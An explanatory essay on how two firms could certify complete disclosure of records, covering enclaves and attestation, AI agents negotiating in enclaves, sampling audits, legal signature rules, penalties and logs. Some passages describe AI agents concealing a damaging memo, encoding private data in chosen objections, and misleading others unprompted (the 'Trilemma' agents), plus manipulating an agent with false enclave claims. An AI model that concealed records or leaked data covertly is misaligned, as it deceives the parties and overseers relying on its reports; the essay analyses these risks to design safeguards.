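Firm A still needs to know that the agreed program is running in the enclave before it sends its pool. It can check this through remote attestation. Usually, the processor computes the program's hash when the program starts and signs it with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. Firm A checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it agreed to. If both checks pass, Firm A encrypts its pool so that only that enclave can open it. Firm B makes the same checks before sending its own pool.

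The firms also have to agree on which machines to accept. In *SRAS* (2024), a scheme for attestation among several parties, the participants first negotiate a common policy that specifies the permitted programs and hardware.

Attestation proves which program is running, but the program could contain mistakes, so both firms need to examine its code beforehand. Attestation also doesn't show that Firm A loaded all its records. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) notes the same limit for checks on committed data.

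### Two agents inside an enclave

An enclave could also hold AI agents that read the records and argue about them. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for inventors, who often have to reveal an idea before an investor will pay for it, even though the investor could then use the idea without paying.

In the proposal, each side sends an agent into the enclave. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, and the agents negotiate a price. If both accept, the program releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either refuses, the program deletes everything, and nobody outside learns what the agents discussed.

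Suppose an invention is worth 0.8 with the investor's help and 0.4 without it. A deal creates an extra 0.4, which the model assumes the agents split equally, so the inventor receives 0.6 and the investor keeps 0.2. Without an enclave, the inventor would reveal nothing, and there would be no deal.

The main attraction for a joint certificate is that Firm B's agent could read Firm A's entire pool, which would give both agents the shared knowledge debate requires. Firm B's agent could find the debt memo, object to its omission, and then be deleted along with everything it had read.

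Stephenson and colleagues explain why this is better than having one side prove selected facts. A buyer who receives proof that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel might expect a forklift and get an elephant. To avoid this, the buyer would have to think of the right questions in advance, whereas an agent that can see the whole thing will know what to ask. Firm B has the same difficulty in asking about a memo it has never heard of.

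The rules for releasing information would have to change, however. An inventor can walk away from a deal, and the enclave then deletes everything. If Firm A had a damaging memo, it would always prefer to walk away. To certify full disclosure, the enclave must therefore release relevant records even if Firm A's agent objects.

Firm B's agent might also try to smuggle out private information in its objections. If it can name any 20 of the 99,050 excluded records, its choice can encode about 270 bits, which is more than enough for a bank account number. A reviewer inside the enclave should therefore rule on the objections, and the program should release only those that succeed. This limits what the agent can send, although the agent might still convey a little through its choice of valid objections.

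Stephenson and colleagues also consider agents that make mistakes, such as an investor's agent that might offer too much or too little. The inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low, and a budget cap limits overpayment. In one example, the investor wants to pay 60% of an invention's value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without a cap, the investor expects to lose money once its agent's errors can exceed 0.4 in either direction. With a cap, that threshold rises to 0.6.

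These safeguards are less useful for records. If an agent releases Firm A's pricing formula by mistake, Firm A can't get it back, and a cap on the number of records released would only limit how many such mistakes occur. A missed memo is even harder to guard against, because Firm B can't reject a certificate over a memo its agent overlooked, whereas the inventor's agent can recognise a low offer.

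### Whether agents behave differently in an enclave

The inventor gains from the enclave only if its agent speaks freely there. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested this with ten language models, each playing an inventor's agent that had to answer an investor's question about an invention. They varied what the agent learned about its surroundings, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored how much of the invention each reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The study used ten inventions and five repetitions, for 2,000 runs in total.

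| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| There was no enclave | 0.303 |
| It was in an enclave | 0.445 |
| It was in an enclave, and an attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| It was in an enclave, but an attestation check failed | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check. After a successful check, seven disclosed more and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its average disclosure from 0.24 to 0.64, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its average from 0.57 to 0.16. GPT-5.2 hardly changed.

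Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models can detect danger but cannot reliably verify safety. That conclusion may be too strong, because an agent might believe it was in an enclave and still hold back for another reason, such as general caution about trade secrets. None of the agents was in an enclave, and the attestation result was simulated. The models also predate the strongest ones available in December 2026.

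In an earlier trial, the same researchers expected AI players of the board game Diplomacy to form more alliances if they could negotiate in an enclave, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones.

Certification would be safer if the agent did not decide what to disclose. Ordinary software could verify the attestation and then load the whole pool, so distrust of its surroundings could not lead Firm A's agent to hold back the memo. This would also help protect Firm A from a dishonest opponent. In the experiment, an unsupported claim that the agent was in an enclave raised disclosure by nearly half, so the opponent might extract secrets by making that claim.

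### Trusting the hardware

Enclaves are not perfectly secure. In a side-channel attack, a spy program infers secrets from traces of the processor's activity, such as how long operations take. In 2018 an attack called Foreshadow extracted attestation keys from Intel's enclaves. TEE.fail, an attack announced in October 2025, also extracts such keys, using a device that costs less than $1,000 and sits between the processor and its memory.

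A stolen attestation key could defeat the arrangement. If Firm A had the key, it could run its own program and produce a signed statement that the program was the agreed one. Firm B would then send its pool to a machine that Firm A could read, and receive a worthless certificate in return.

So neither firm should host the enclave. Stephenson and colleagues recommend "proof of cloud", meant to guard against physical access to the machine. The firms would still have to trust the people who run the data centre.

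Another of their suggestions is to split a secret among enclaves from several providers, so that at least k of them would have to collude to reconstruct it. Let p be the chance of detecting each provider's breach and C the penalty. Stephenson and colleagues' model treats a secret as safe if its value is no more than

k × C × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 20% chance of detection and a penalty of $10 million, one provider can safely hold a secret worth up to $2.5 million. If three providers would have to collude, the limit rises to about $28.6 million. This assumes that the chances of detection are independent, which may not be true if one flaw affects every provider's chips. Splitting records among providers protects them better in storage than in use, because an agent that reads the memo needs all of it in one place. In principle, the firms could avoid this with secure multi-party computation,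 which lets several machines calculate a joint result without any of them seeing all the data. That would be much easier for the critical points protocol than for a large AI model.

Attestation also requires trust in the chip's maker. If the maker abused its signing keys, or a government forced it to, it could vouch for a false enclave. Two commercial firms might reasonably accept this risk, since the maker would have little interest in their dispute. A state probably would not if the maker was in its rival's territory. This is one reason Cankaya and colleagues designed their device, which hashes a data centre's traffic, to work without a processor that both sides trust.

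The two sides could run the same program in enclaves on chips from two different makers and accept a certificate only if the results matched. If each enclave had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that both were compromised and could produce the same false result would be 0.25%. But both enclaves would hold the records, so the chance that at least one could leak them would rise from 5% to nearly 10%.

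## Estimating what was missed by sampling

Even if two enclaves return matching results, the program inside them could have missed the debt memo. To estimate how much it missed, someone has to read a sample of the excluded records and judge whether they are relevant. The size of the sample depends mostly on how many missed records Firm B will tolerate.

### How large the sample has to be

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that judging only the disclosed records can't guarantee any limit on the number of missing relevant records below the size of the excluded pool. For example, two versions of Firm A could disclose the same 950 records, with nothing relevant in the excluded pool in one version and everything relevant in the other. Someone who judges only the disclosed records can't tell the two apart and has to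 give the same limit for both. The only safe limit is 99,050, the number of records in the excluded pool.

The sample therefore has to come from the excluded pool. Under the rule of three, if n randomly chosen records include no relevant one, the share of relevant records in the pool is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A sample of 300 with no relevant records shows only that less than about 1% of the excluded pool is relevant. Firm A could still have left out about 980 relevant records, more than the 950 it disclosed, which would put its recall below 50%.

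Suppose the firms want to rule out m or more missing records among N₀ excluded ones, with at most a probability δ of passing a search that missed that many. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that it is enough to draw

n = N₀ × (1 − δ^(1/m))

records at random and find none that is relevant. For N₀ = 99,050, m = 50 and δ = 0.05, n is 5,761. If that sample is clean, the firms can say with 95% confidence that Firm A left out at most 49 relevant records, so its recall is at least 950/999, or 95.1%.

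A cleverer audit could not do much better. Suppose an audit wrongly passes Firm A at most 5% of the time when 50 records are missing, and passes a flawless search at least 95% of the time. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, when nothing is missing, it must examine an average of at least

(1 − 0.05 − 0.05) × 99,050 / 50 ≈ 1,783

excluded records. To see why, take an excluded pool with nothing relevant in it and swap in 50 relevant records at random positions. Unless the auditor happens to open one of them, everything looks the same as before and the auditor passes Firm A again. The auditor must therefore open enough records to be likely to hit one, which takes a number on the order of N₀/m. This is true even if the auditor also reads every disclosed record and uses each result to decide where to look next.

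An honest party can easily fail a test that allows no relevant records in the sample. If Firm A had left out only 10 relevant records, its recall would be 99%, but a sample of 5,761 would still include at least one of them 45% of the time. The firms could agree in advance to tolerate one relevant record in the sample. They would then need to sample about 9,050 records to rule out 50 omissions, but if Firm A had omitted only 10, it would pass 77% of the time instead of 55%.

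### When a single record decides the case

A random sample is as likely to include a carefully hidden memo as a routine invoice, so Firm A can lower its risk by hiding fewer records but not by choosing which ones to hide. The table shows the chance that a sample from the 99,050 excluded records contains at least one omission.

| Records sampled | 1 omission | 10 omissions | 50 omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
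| 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 5,761 | 6% | 45% | 95% |
| 25,641 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 94,098 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If Firm A hid only the debt memo, a sample of 1,000 would catch it about 1% of the time. If Firm B initially thought there was a 20% chance that Firm A was hiding such a memo, a clean sample should lower that to only 19.8%. Sampling could still deter Firm A, but only with a penalty large enough to make up for the low chance of detection.

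High recall doesn't solve this problem. If Firm A disclosed 999 of its 1,000 relevant records, its recall would be 99.9%, but the missing record could be the memo. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) gives the example of a patent search, where one earlier document describing the invention is enough to defeat the application. Finding 95% of such documents is more than anyone needs if there are twenty, but if there is only one, the search fails unless it finds that document.

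When evidence accumulates gradually, low recall can be good enough. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026), by the same researchers, used 135 sets of medical studies to decide whether a diagnostic test was accurate enough. One method, which stopped reading once the answer seemed clear, found on average only 31% of the relevant studies for one measure of accuracy and 42% for the other, yet it reached the same conclusion as the full evidence 97% and 93% of the time. Stopping at 70% recall gave the same conclusion 96% and 89% of the time. But nobody was choosing which studies to leave out, as Firm A's agent might.

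Firm B can improve its odds of finding the memo if it has some idea where to look. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that auditors can divide the excluded pool into parts, sample the suspicious parts more heavily and still give a valid guarantee. Suppose 2,000 of Firm A's excluded records come from its directors in the months when the debt arose. If the memo is among them, a sample of 1,000 from that group would have a 50% chance of including it, and reading all 2,000 would be certain to find it.

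It may even be worth reading the whole excluded pool. Fletcher and Stevenson recommend reading on for as long as the expected value of the next document exceeds the cost of reading it. If the memo would be worth $1 million to Firm B and there is a 20% chance that it is in the excluded pool, then reading one random record is worth

0.2 × $1,000,000 / 99,050 ≈ $2

That is probably too little to pay a lawyer but plenty to run an AI reviewer. A neutral AI reviewer could therefore read everything, and people could read a sample to measure how often the reviewer is wrong. The memo would then be missed only if the reviewer misjudged it, which is more likely if the memo's wording is unusual.

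### Two searches of the same pool

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. If both firms' agents searched the same pool of records, this method, called capture-recapture, could estimate how many relevant records they missed. They might search inside an enclave, or in files that the joint venture owned.

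Suppose Firm A's agent finds 900 relevant records, Firm B's agent finds 800, and 720 are on both lists. Firm B's agent has found 80% of the records on Firm A's list. If the two searches are independent, it has probably found about 80% of all the relevant records too, so the estimated total is

900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000

Between them, the agents have found 900 + 800 − 720 = 980 records, which leaves 20 that neither has seen.

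The estimate is too low if the agents share blind spots, as copies of the same model probably would. Suppose there are 1,000 relevant records and the agents find 900 and 800 of them, but shared blind spots raise the overlap to 780. The estimated total is then 900 × 800 / 780, or about 923. The agents have found 920 records between them, so only about 3 seem to be missing when 80 actually are.

Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, adapt the method to literature screening. They mention that others had used it to estimate how many faults remained hidden in a software package and how many papers a literature review had missed. In the literature reviews, several people searched separately and compared their lists. Bron and colleagues instead use five machine-learning classifiers, each trained on its own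 examples, and a person judges the documents the classifiers suggest.

Their estimate of the number of unseen relevant documents is

f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₁ is the number that exactly one classifier has found and f₂ is the number that exactly two have found. If many documents are on only one list, there are probably many more on none. In one simulated run, the collection held 2,481 documents, of which 120 were relevant. After 500 judgements, the classifiers had found 92 relevant documents, including 40 that only one had found and 33 that two had found. The estimated total was

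92 + 40² / (2 × 33) ≈ 116

which is close to the true figure, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 103 to 145.

Bron and colleagues describe the estimate as a lower bound, because some documents are harder to find than others. A document that is hard for one classifier to find is often hard for the rest, which has the same effect as a shared blind spot. Firm B should therefore treat an estimate of 20 unseen records as good evidence that the search is incomplete, but an estimate of 3 as weak evidence that it is complete.

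Comparing the lists could also reveal deliberate omissions. In the example, Firm A's agent reported 720 of the 800 records that Firm B's agent found, or 90%. Suppose 40 of those 800 are damaging to Firm A, and its agent reported only 24 of them, or 60%, compared with 92% of the others. The damaging records might be harder to recognise, but Firm B would have good reason to ask about the difference.

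Firm B can run a rough version of this test without access to Firm A's pool. For example, a bank and a supplier might give Firm B copies of 80 relevant records that Firm A should also hold. If Firm A disclosed only 60 of them, its recall may be nearer 75% than 95%, at least for records that outsiders have seen.

An auditor with access to the pool could instead test whether the search finds a hidden set of relevant records. Bron and colleagues describe a method in which people draw random documents until they have found a set number of relevant ones, usually ten. The search then starts afresh, with no information about those ten, and stops only when it has found them all. A search with 70% recall would find all ten only about 3% of the time, so finding them is good evidence that recall is above 70%. To show recall of 95% with 95% confidence, the auditor would need 59 hidden records. Only 1%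 of Firm A's records are relevant, so the auditor would have to read about 5,900 records to find 59, which saves no work over sampling the excluded pool.

### How much people and AI find

Lawyers can badly overestimate how much their searches find. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a law review article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, describes a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron. Experienced lawyers in the study believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but the true figure was about 20%.

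In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two document review tools from the software company Relativity. One was a generative AI tool that classified documents by itself. The other was an older machine-learning program that chose documents for a team of 24 people to judge. Both worked on the same 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. An expert judged a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant. Measured against the expert's judgements, the AI had recall of 87.7% (95% confidence interval 77.9 to 94.2%), and the team had 64.4% (52.3 to 75.3%). Only 29% of the documents the AI selected were relevant, compared with 39% for the team. But the AI review took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, while the team took 1,123 hours, according to Cameron's trade-press analysis, *Gen AI TAR*.

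Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* and argue that the comparison was unfair. Redgrave counted every relevant document that the AI selected, but counted those selected by the older program only if the team also judged them relevant. The next table shows recall for both tools under the same counting rule.

| Who makes the final decision | Generative AI | Older program |
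|---|---|---|
| The software | 88% | 97% |
| The review team | 59.5% | 64% |

The older program's 97% is less impressive given that it passed 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, about 76%, to the team. The AI achieved its 88% by selecting only about 22% of the collection. Cormack and Grossman also tested a method of their own, trained on 2,000 of the team's decisions, which roughly matched the AI. Their main point is that most of the gap between 88% and 64% came from disagreement about what was relevant. That point doesn't depend on their own method, in which they have a stake.

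That disagreement was large. The team rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the team considered relevant. In older studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, pairs of professional reviewers agreed on only 16 to 35% of the documents that at least one of them had marked relevant. One expert who repeated his own reviews agreed with himself on 60 to 81%. A recall figure therefore means little unless the firms have agreed on who decides which documents are relevant.

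Researchers outside the legal software business have measured recall in literature screening. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) tested people and AI models on 316 studies known to belong in a review. Two human procedures and two runs of GPT-5.4 each found 82 to 83% of them, while keeping 42 to 45% of all the records for a closer look. Gemini 3.1 found 84% but kept 57%. True recall may have been lower, because the 316 included only studies that somebody had already picked out and checked. If Firm A really achieved 95%, its search did better than any of these.

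### Who draws the sample and who judges it

The calculations assume a random sample and an honest, accurate judge. Firm A should not control either. If it had left out 50 records and could secretly redraw the sample of 5,761 up to 20 times, it would have a 64% chance of getting a sample that contained none of them. To prevent this, Firm A should first publish the root of its hash tree and a fixed list of what it has disclosed. A random number that neither firm controls should then select the records for the audit.

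The sample must also cover everything that Firm A did not disclose. In the Redgrave study, the human team's standard check sampled the documents the team had set aside and reported recall of 100%, but the random sample of the whole collection put recall at 64%. Cameron explains that the standard check could not detect relevant documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. Those rejections also became training examples for the software. A test can also miss records that a keyword filter or a lawyer removed. For reviews that combine several methods, Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a single sample across the whole collection.

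Whoever judges the sample will miss some relevant records too. After seeing the AI's reasoning, Redgrave's expert changed ten documents from irrelevant to relevant and moved six more to borderline. If those ten changes were right, the expert had missed 10 of 83 relevant documents, or about 12%. Cameron points out that nobody tested whether the AI's reasoning could also lead the expert to reverse correct decisions, so the changes might reflect persuasion instead of correction. An auditor should therefore judge each record before seeing any explanation from the agent that excluded it.

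Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to allow for a judge who misses relevant records. If the judge recognises at least a known share s of them, the auditor can either divide the upper limit on missing records by s or keep the limit at 50 and enlarge the sample. With a judge who recognised only 66% of relevant records, as Redgrave's team did when measured against the expert, the auditor would need to sample about 8,700 records instead of 5,761. Both methods assume that the judge has at least a probability s of recognising each relevant record. If neither the judge nor Firm A's agent can recognise certain relevant records, a larger sample won't reveal them.

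A neutral reviewer from a different developer would be a better judge than Firm B's agent, which might call too many records relevant. The auditor could mix some disclosed records into the sample, without identifying them, to see how many the reviewer recognises as relevant. This test might overstate how many missing records the reviewer would catch, because those are probably harder to recognise.

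American courts leave many of these choices to the parties. In litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, a federal court in 2024 required disclosure of recall but declined to set a minimum. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, argue against any fixed target because the right level depends on the stakes and the cost. They recommend a plan, written before the review begins, that specifies who will judge the sample and what result would require more work. In January 2026, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* found no authority declaring generative AI a reasonable way to decide relevance, but the court in Schulte v. LinkedIn accepted such use that July.

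Firm A must also finish its search before anyone draws the sample. If it left out 50 records, a sample of 5,761 would contain about three of them on average. Firm A could disclose those three and point out that nothing relevant remained in the sample, but the other 47 would still be missing. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require that nobody use an audit's results to adjust the search that audit certifies. Firm A can use the three records to improve its search, but it then needs a new random sample. Each new sample is another chance to pass by luck. To keep the total risk of a wrongful pass at 5% over up to ten rounds, the firms can allow 0.5% in each, which raises every sample to about 9,960 records.

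## Who signs, and what a false certificate costs

Even a sample of 9,960 excluded records would include a single hidden memo only about 10% of the time. Whether that chance deters Firm A from hiding the memo depends on what the firm would lose if it turned up. Courts impose such losses by requiring a named person to sign for a disclosure and punishing that person, the client or both if the signature was unjustified.

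### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 26(g) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign each disclosure, document request, answer and objection "in the attorney's own name". A party without a lawyer must sign personally. The other side can ignore an unsigned paper, and the court must strike it unless someone signs it promptly after learning that the signature is missing.

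The signer of a disclosure certifies that it is "complete and correct as of the time it is made". The signer of an answer to a document request certifies that it is consistent with the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonably burdensome, but does not certify that it is complete. In both cases, the signer certifies only a belief formed "after a reasonable inquiry".

The stronger wording applies to disclosures each side must make without a request. These are mainly the witnesses and documents a party plans to use in its own case, so they would not include Firm A's debt memo. Firm B would have to request the memo, which is why it matters whether "complete and correct" also covers answers to document requests.

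Courts have disagreed about this. In Moore v. Publicis Groupe, a 2012 New York case, Magistrate Judge Peck limited the phrase to disclosures. He wrote that in cases with large amounts of data, no lawyer "could honestly certify that its production is 'complete.'" A federal court in Georgia took the same view in United States v. Fresenius in 2014. McConnell cites both decisions and calls the demand for such a certificate "a sanctions trap."

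Grullon v. Lewis, decided in New York in June 2025, reached the opposite result. Two defendants, one of them a minor for much of the case, had searched their own devices and accounts with little or no supervision. The court applied "complete and correct" to their discovery responses and held that their lawyer had not made a reasonable inquiry. A lawyer must check a client's own search for significant gaps rather than assume it is complete. Berman (2025), in *Fed.R.Civ.P. 26(g) Was Violated by Permitting Client Searches*, reports this reading of Rule 26(g) without objecting to it.

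McConnell's reading fits the text better, because the rule attaches the phrase to "a disclosure". But the Grullon court could have reached the same result without relying on the phrase, since an unsupervised search by a teenager is hardly a reasonable inquiry under either wording.

Under either reading, the signature is not a guarantee. If Firm A's lawyer supervised a careful search that missed 50 records, the lawyer has broken no rule. The court is required to impose a sanction only if the certification violated the rule "without substantial justification". Adding "to the best of our belief" would not fully lower a joint certificate to this standard, because an agent that has measured its own recall at 95% has evidence that some records are probably missing.

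### What the opponent can learn before signing

Under Rule 26(g), each side signs only for its own papers. If Firm B's agent also signs for Firm A's disclosure, its reasonable inquiry has to cover Firm A's search. The Grullon court would not let a lawyer accept a client's search without checking it, and an opponent's search deserves less trust than a client's.

Schulte v. LinkedIn is discouraging for anyone seeking such an inquiry. Judge Laurel Beeler signed the order on 30 June 2026 in an antitrust suit by LinkedIn subscribers. The discovery rules the two sides had agreed in 2023 required a party only to disclose that it would use "technology assisted review", a term lawyers had mostly applied to older machine-learning tools. Beeler treated LinkedIn's generative AI as technology assisted review and held that LinkedIn had disclosed more than the rules required. In the passages quoted in eDiscovery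 Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026), she adds that "mere speculation" about a deficient search does not justify an inquiry into it. But she ordered the parties to discuss LinkedIn's search strings and allowed the plaintiffs to return to court if the two sides could not agree.

The same order also covered records outside the pool. The plaintiffs wanted text messages from nineteen employees' work and personal phones, but the 2023 rules excluded text messages unless the plaintiffs showed good cause. According to Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026), the plaintiffs could not identify one substantive business discussion that took place only by text. Under such a rule, the thirty messages on the private phone of Firm A's sales director would probably be safe from disclosure, because a conversation that exists only on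 a phone leaves little evidence anywhere else.

Other courts do not have to follow Schulte. On 2 July 2026, in the Federal Trade Commission's case against Uber, a court in the same district ordered the company to hand over a random sample of training documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, contrast the two decisions and expect courts to keep disagreeing when the parties have not agreed on a protocol.

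The parties in James v. Cerebras Systems did agree one, and its terms would give an opponent's agent much more to work with. Each side must disclose:

- the identity, version and hosting environment of every AI model
- how it chose the documents that the AI reviewed, and which types it left out
- how many documents the AI put in each category
- how often it changed the prompts, and how each change affected the results
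- who supervised the review and how they checked for invented or misread content

Under the agreement, people must confirm every privilege decision, and each side must keep its prompt logs and configuration records. A party can withhold a proprietary prompt, but must log it and let the other side's lawyers inspect it. The judge entered the agreement as an order, so a party that breaks it also risks the penalties for disobeying a court. Twigger doubts that most lawyers would accept these terms, and suggests that the lawyers in this case did because a detailed agreement is cheaper than a series of disputes.

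The protocol is still a weak test for a single memo. It requires a sample with 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points, or about 2,340 records from Firm A's excluded pool. The memo would have a 2.4% chance of being in that sample. Even then, the protocol requires corrective measures only if more than 3% of the sample, about 70 records, is relevant.

Minerva26 points out that the Schulte plaintiffs asked the court for nearly the same information that the Cerebras parties had volunteered. But Schulte limits only what a court will compel, and no court can compel Firm B's agent to co-sign, so the agent can refuse until it receives the prompts, logs and test results. This right to refuse is most useful if the firms agree on its terms before a dispute begins, perhaps in the joint venture contract.

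Signing without that information could hurt Firm B. If the memo surfaced later, Firm A could argue that Firm B's own agent had found the search satisfactory. The certificate should therefore list what each agent was able to inspect and state that signing does not waive later claims.

### How large the penalty has to be

Let g be Firm A's gain from hiding the memo, p the probability that someone exposes it, and F everything Firm A then loses, including the gain itself if a court takes it back. Hiding the memo is a bad bet if

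p × F > g

or F > g / p. If the chance of exposure is 1%, the loss has to exceed 100 times the gain. A memo worth $1 million to Firm A would need a loss of more than $100 million.

Denise Rossi's case shows how far real penalties can fall short of deterring concealment. California equally divides property that a couple acquires during marriage, so honest disclosure should have left her with half the winnings. Hiding them could gain her the other half, but when she was exposed, she lost all of them. The penalty F was therefore only twice the gain g, which deters concealment only if the chance of exposure is above 50%.

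Detection makes a large difference. Suppose a sample has a 1% chance of catching the memo and a trace held by an outsider has an independent 10% chance. The combined probability is

1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 10.9%

and the necessary loss falls from $100 million to about $9 million.

Even $9 million would be a harsh punishment for an honest mistake. If Firm A's agent accidentally missed 50 records, a sample of 1,000 would find at least one of them 40% of the time. If the court imposed the penalty regardless of fault, that mistake would cost Firm A an average of $3.6 million. The court therefore has to distinguish concealment from error. If it can prove concealment in only half of the cases where a hidden memo comes to light, p is effectively halved, and the necessary loss rises to about $18 million.

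### Where the penalty could come from

Rule 26(g) specifically mentions only one sanction, payment of the other side's reasonable expenses, including lawyers' fees, although a court can choose another. If Firm A has to give up its $1 million gain and pay $200,000 of Firm B's costs, F is $1.2 million, which deters Firm A only if exposure is at least 83% likely.

Cost shifting may do more by encouraging Firm B to investigate, much as a bounty would. If an investigation costs $300,000 and the memo is worth $1 million to Firm B, investigating is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 30%. If Firm A must reimburse the cost whenever Firm B succeeds, that threshold falls to 23%.

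Reopening a settlement takes back what Firm A gained, but that isn't enough to deter it. The penalty F would only equal the gain g, so Firm A would at worst end up where honesty would have left it. The penalty also has to be larger if the settlement stays open for less time. If the memo has a 2% chance of surfacing each year, it has an 18% chance of surfacing within ten years, so a certificate that expires after one year would need a penalty nine times as large as one that lasts ten. But Firm B also wants finality, since Firm A could reopen the settlement too.

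A court can also draw an adverse inference, assuming that a missing record would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. A reply that mentions the memo may be enough to prove that it existed, even if nobody finds the memo itself. For lost electronic records, however, American federal courts can draw this inference only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. The inference also can't cost Firm A more than it has at stake in the case. If the dispute is worth $5 million and disclosing the memo would have cost Firm A $1 million of that, the chance of exposure has to be above 20% to make hiding it worse on average than disclosing it, even if exposure would cost Firm A the full $5 million.

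These penalties work only if Firm A can pay them. If it has $3 million left after the joint venture ends, it can lose no more than that, whatever a court orders. Each firm could instead deposit a bond with a third party, which would pay it to the other firm if deliberate concealment came to light. If tying up the money costs a firm 5% a year, a $9 million bond held for five years costs $2.25 million. That's more than the memo is worth, and an honest firm would pay it too. With a 50% chance of exposure, a $2 million bond would be enough and would cost $500,000. Bonds are therefore affordable only where detection is already fairly good.

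### Who pays when an agent signs

An AI agent has no money or professional licence to lose, so someone else has to bear the penalty for a false certificate. Rule 26(g) also does not allow an agent to sign, so a discovery response with only an agent's signature would count as unsigned.

The principal is the obvious choice because it gains from the concealment. Civil penalties can apply even if nobody at Firm A told the agent to hide anything, but criminal law usually requires a person with a guilty state of mind. On 3 December 2026 the US Attorney General, Todd Blanche, issued a memorandum on how prosecutors should evaluate companies that use AI. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) explains that handing a task to AI does not shield a company or its staff. But unexpected behaviour by the system does not by itself create criminal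 liability. Prosecutors would normally need to show that responsible people took part knowingly or, for some offences, deliberately avoided finding out.

This leaves a gap for agents like those in *Trilemma*, which worked out from private messages what their principals wanted to avoid and then misled others without being told to. If Firm A's agent hid the memo this way, there might be nobody to prosecute. A joint certificate should therefore make each principal liable by contract if its agent deliberately conceals something, whether or not anyone ordered it to.

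A lawyer may be easier to deter than the principal because the lawyer gains less. Suppose a false certificate would bring the lawyer another $50,000 in fees from a grateful client. At an effective detection rate of 5.45%, a loss of about $920,000 would deter the lawyer, and losing their licence could easily cost more than that. But the penalty deters only a lawyer who knows what the agent did. Under the reasoning in Grullon, a lawyer who trusts the agent's search without testing it would be taking a serious risk, so the lawyer at least has a reason to test it.

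The developer may know nothing about Firm A's records, but it trains the agent and sees what happens across many disputes. If its agents hid one memo in each of 1,000 cases, and each memo had an independent 1% chance of being exposed, the chance of at least one exposure would be more than 99.99%. A developer that stood to lose its certification business if someone proved that its training had led agents to hide documents would therefore have a strong reason to prevent this. Firm A could still write a dishonest prompt, so the developer should be liable for the model's training and the principal for the instructions it gives.

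An insurer could compensate Firm B if Firm A ran out of money, as insurers already do for some warranties in company sales. The insurer would also have a reason to demand audits before offering cover. But if the policy covered deliberate concealment, Firm A would have less to fear. The insurer could recover the money from Firm A in such cases, but only if Firm A were solvent.

### Logs as evidence

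Assigning the penalty correctly requires knowing why the memo was missing. Blanche's memo asks prosecutors to check whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of people's instructions, decisions and warnings, and of what the AI did. According to Robinson, its suggested questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across systems and outside companies. Prosecutors should also ask whether it was reasonable for a company to choose zero data retention, an arrangement in which the AI provider does not store prompts and outputs.

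The memo concerns federal investigations, not civil discovery. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the memo as saying that it creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular record-keeping procedure. The memo also warns that instructions to "follow the law" are not enough to show that a company's controls work. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force behind the guidance, urged companies in the announcement to "welcome independent testing" (Department of Justice, 2026).

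For a joint certificate, the log should record the agent's decision on every document, with the time, the model version and the prompt in force. It should also include all messages between the agents and every change that a person made. If the debt memo later surfaced, the log could help distinguish several explanations:

| What the log contains | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No entry for the memo | The memo never entered the pool, or someone removed the entry |
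| One decision that the memo was irrelevant | The agent misjudged it, or disguised its reasons |
| A decision that the memo was relevant, but no disclosure | The agent or a person withheld it |
| A decision that the memo was relevant, then a new prompt and the opposite decision | Someone may have changed the instructions to exclude it |

Some review software already produces much of this. Berman and colleagues describe LinkedIn's tool, which gives each document a relevance score, a written explanation and an argument against its own conclusion. They consider it an open question whether courts will order parties to disclose these outputs. An agent's explanation might not be its real reason, but a record of what it decided and when is still useful.

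Investigators may also want to rerun the agent on the same records, which requires the same version of the model. Twigger wonders whether the Cerebras parties must document every update to tools that change almost daily. The developer could keep a copy of each version that has signed a certificate until the period for challenging that certificate ends.

Firm A should not be able to edit the log after the memo surfaces. It could prevent this by adding each day's entries to its hash tree and publishing the new root. A neutral custodian could protect legal advice and trade secrets by holding an encrypted copy of the log and opening the relevant entries only if Firm B produced evidence of an omission.

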